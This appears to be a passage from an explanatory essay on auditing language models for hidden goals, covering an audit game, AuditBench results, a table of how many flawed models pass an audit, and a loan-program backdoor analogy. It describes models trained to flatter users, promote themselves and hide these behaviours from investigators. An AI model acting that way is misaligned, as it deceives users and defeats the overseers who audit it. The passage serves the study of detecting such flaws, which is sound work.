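The model's hidden goal was a known right answer, and people could find it without understanding the whole network. But the researchers had a dataset that included the documents used to train the goal into the model. These were a small fraction of the dataset but were obviously suspicious, so some solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. Google DeepMind's team thinks the experiment taught people something real about finding hidden goals, but doubts that such a search would work outside it. A developer worried about a goal that arose by accident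 may have no suspicious documents to find.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests more models and more tools, and has an AI agent do the investigating. The models have various hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or promoting themselves, and the researchers trained them further not to confess. The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent identified the hidden behaviour 51.3% of the time in the easiest group of models and 22.2% of the time in the hardest.

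Tools that read a model's internal activity raised the success rate only from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models, and made almost no difference in another. The most successful tools used only what the model wrote. Some of the behaviours also showed up in ordinary conversation, where an investigator can notice them without looking inside the model.

### Finding one flaw and ruling out others

As with the newsgroup classifier, one flaw is enough to reject a model, but an audit that finds none doesn't show that the model is safe. If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden flaw, an audit that never raises a false alarm could still miss some of them.

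| Chance that the audit finds a flaw | Flawed models it catches | Models that pass | Flawed models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51.3% | 51 | 949 | 49 (about 5%) |
| 22.2% | 22 | 978 | 78 (about 8%) |

Before the audit, each model had a 10% chance of being flawed. Passing lowers this to about 5% or 8%. Repeating the audit would help a lot if each attempt had an independent chance of finding a flaw, but tools that can't detect a certain kind of flaw will miss it every time. An audit of planted flaws also can't measure how often the same tools would find flaws that nobody planted, which might be harder or easier to detect.

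The bank's loan program shows why full understanding would be valuable. Suppose someone had secretly added a rule that approves any application whose number ends in 7777. Only one application in 10,000 would trigger it, so a broker who had sent in 500 would have about a 5% chance of having triggered it. The programmer could find the rule in seconds by reading the code. If there were no such rule, she could be certain of that too by reading the whole program. If she had read only nine pages of a ten-page program, she could explain most of what it does but couldn't rule out a secret rule on the last page.

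Researchers who study large language models don't know how much they have left to understand. The summary of Nanda's interview with Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should be enough to "muddle through", as long as developers also use other techniques to fill the gaps. If the tools miss different concepts at different times, watching the model for longer will eventually reveal most of them. But if they always miss the same tenth, and a dangerous goal depends on one of those concepts, watching for longer with those tools won't reveal it. The other techniques would then have to catch the problem, which they can only do if they don't have the same blind spot.
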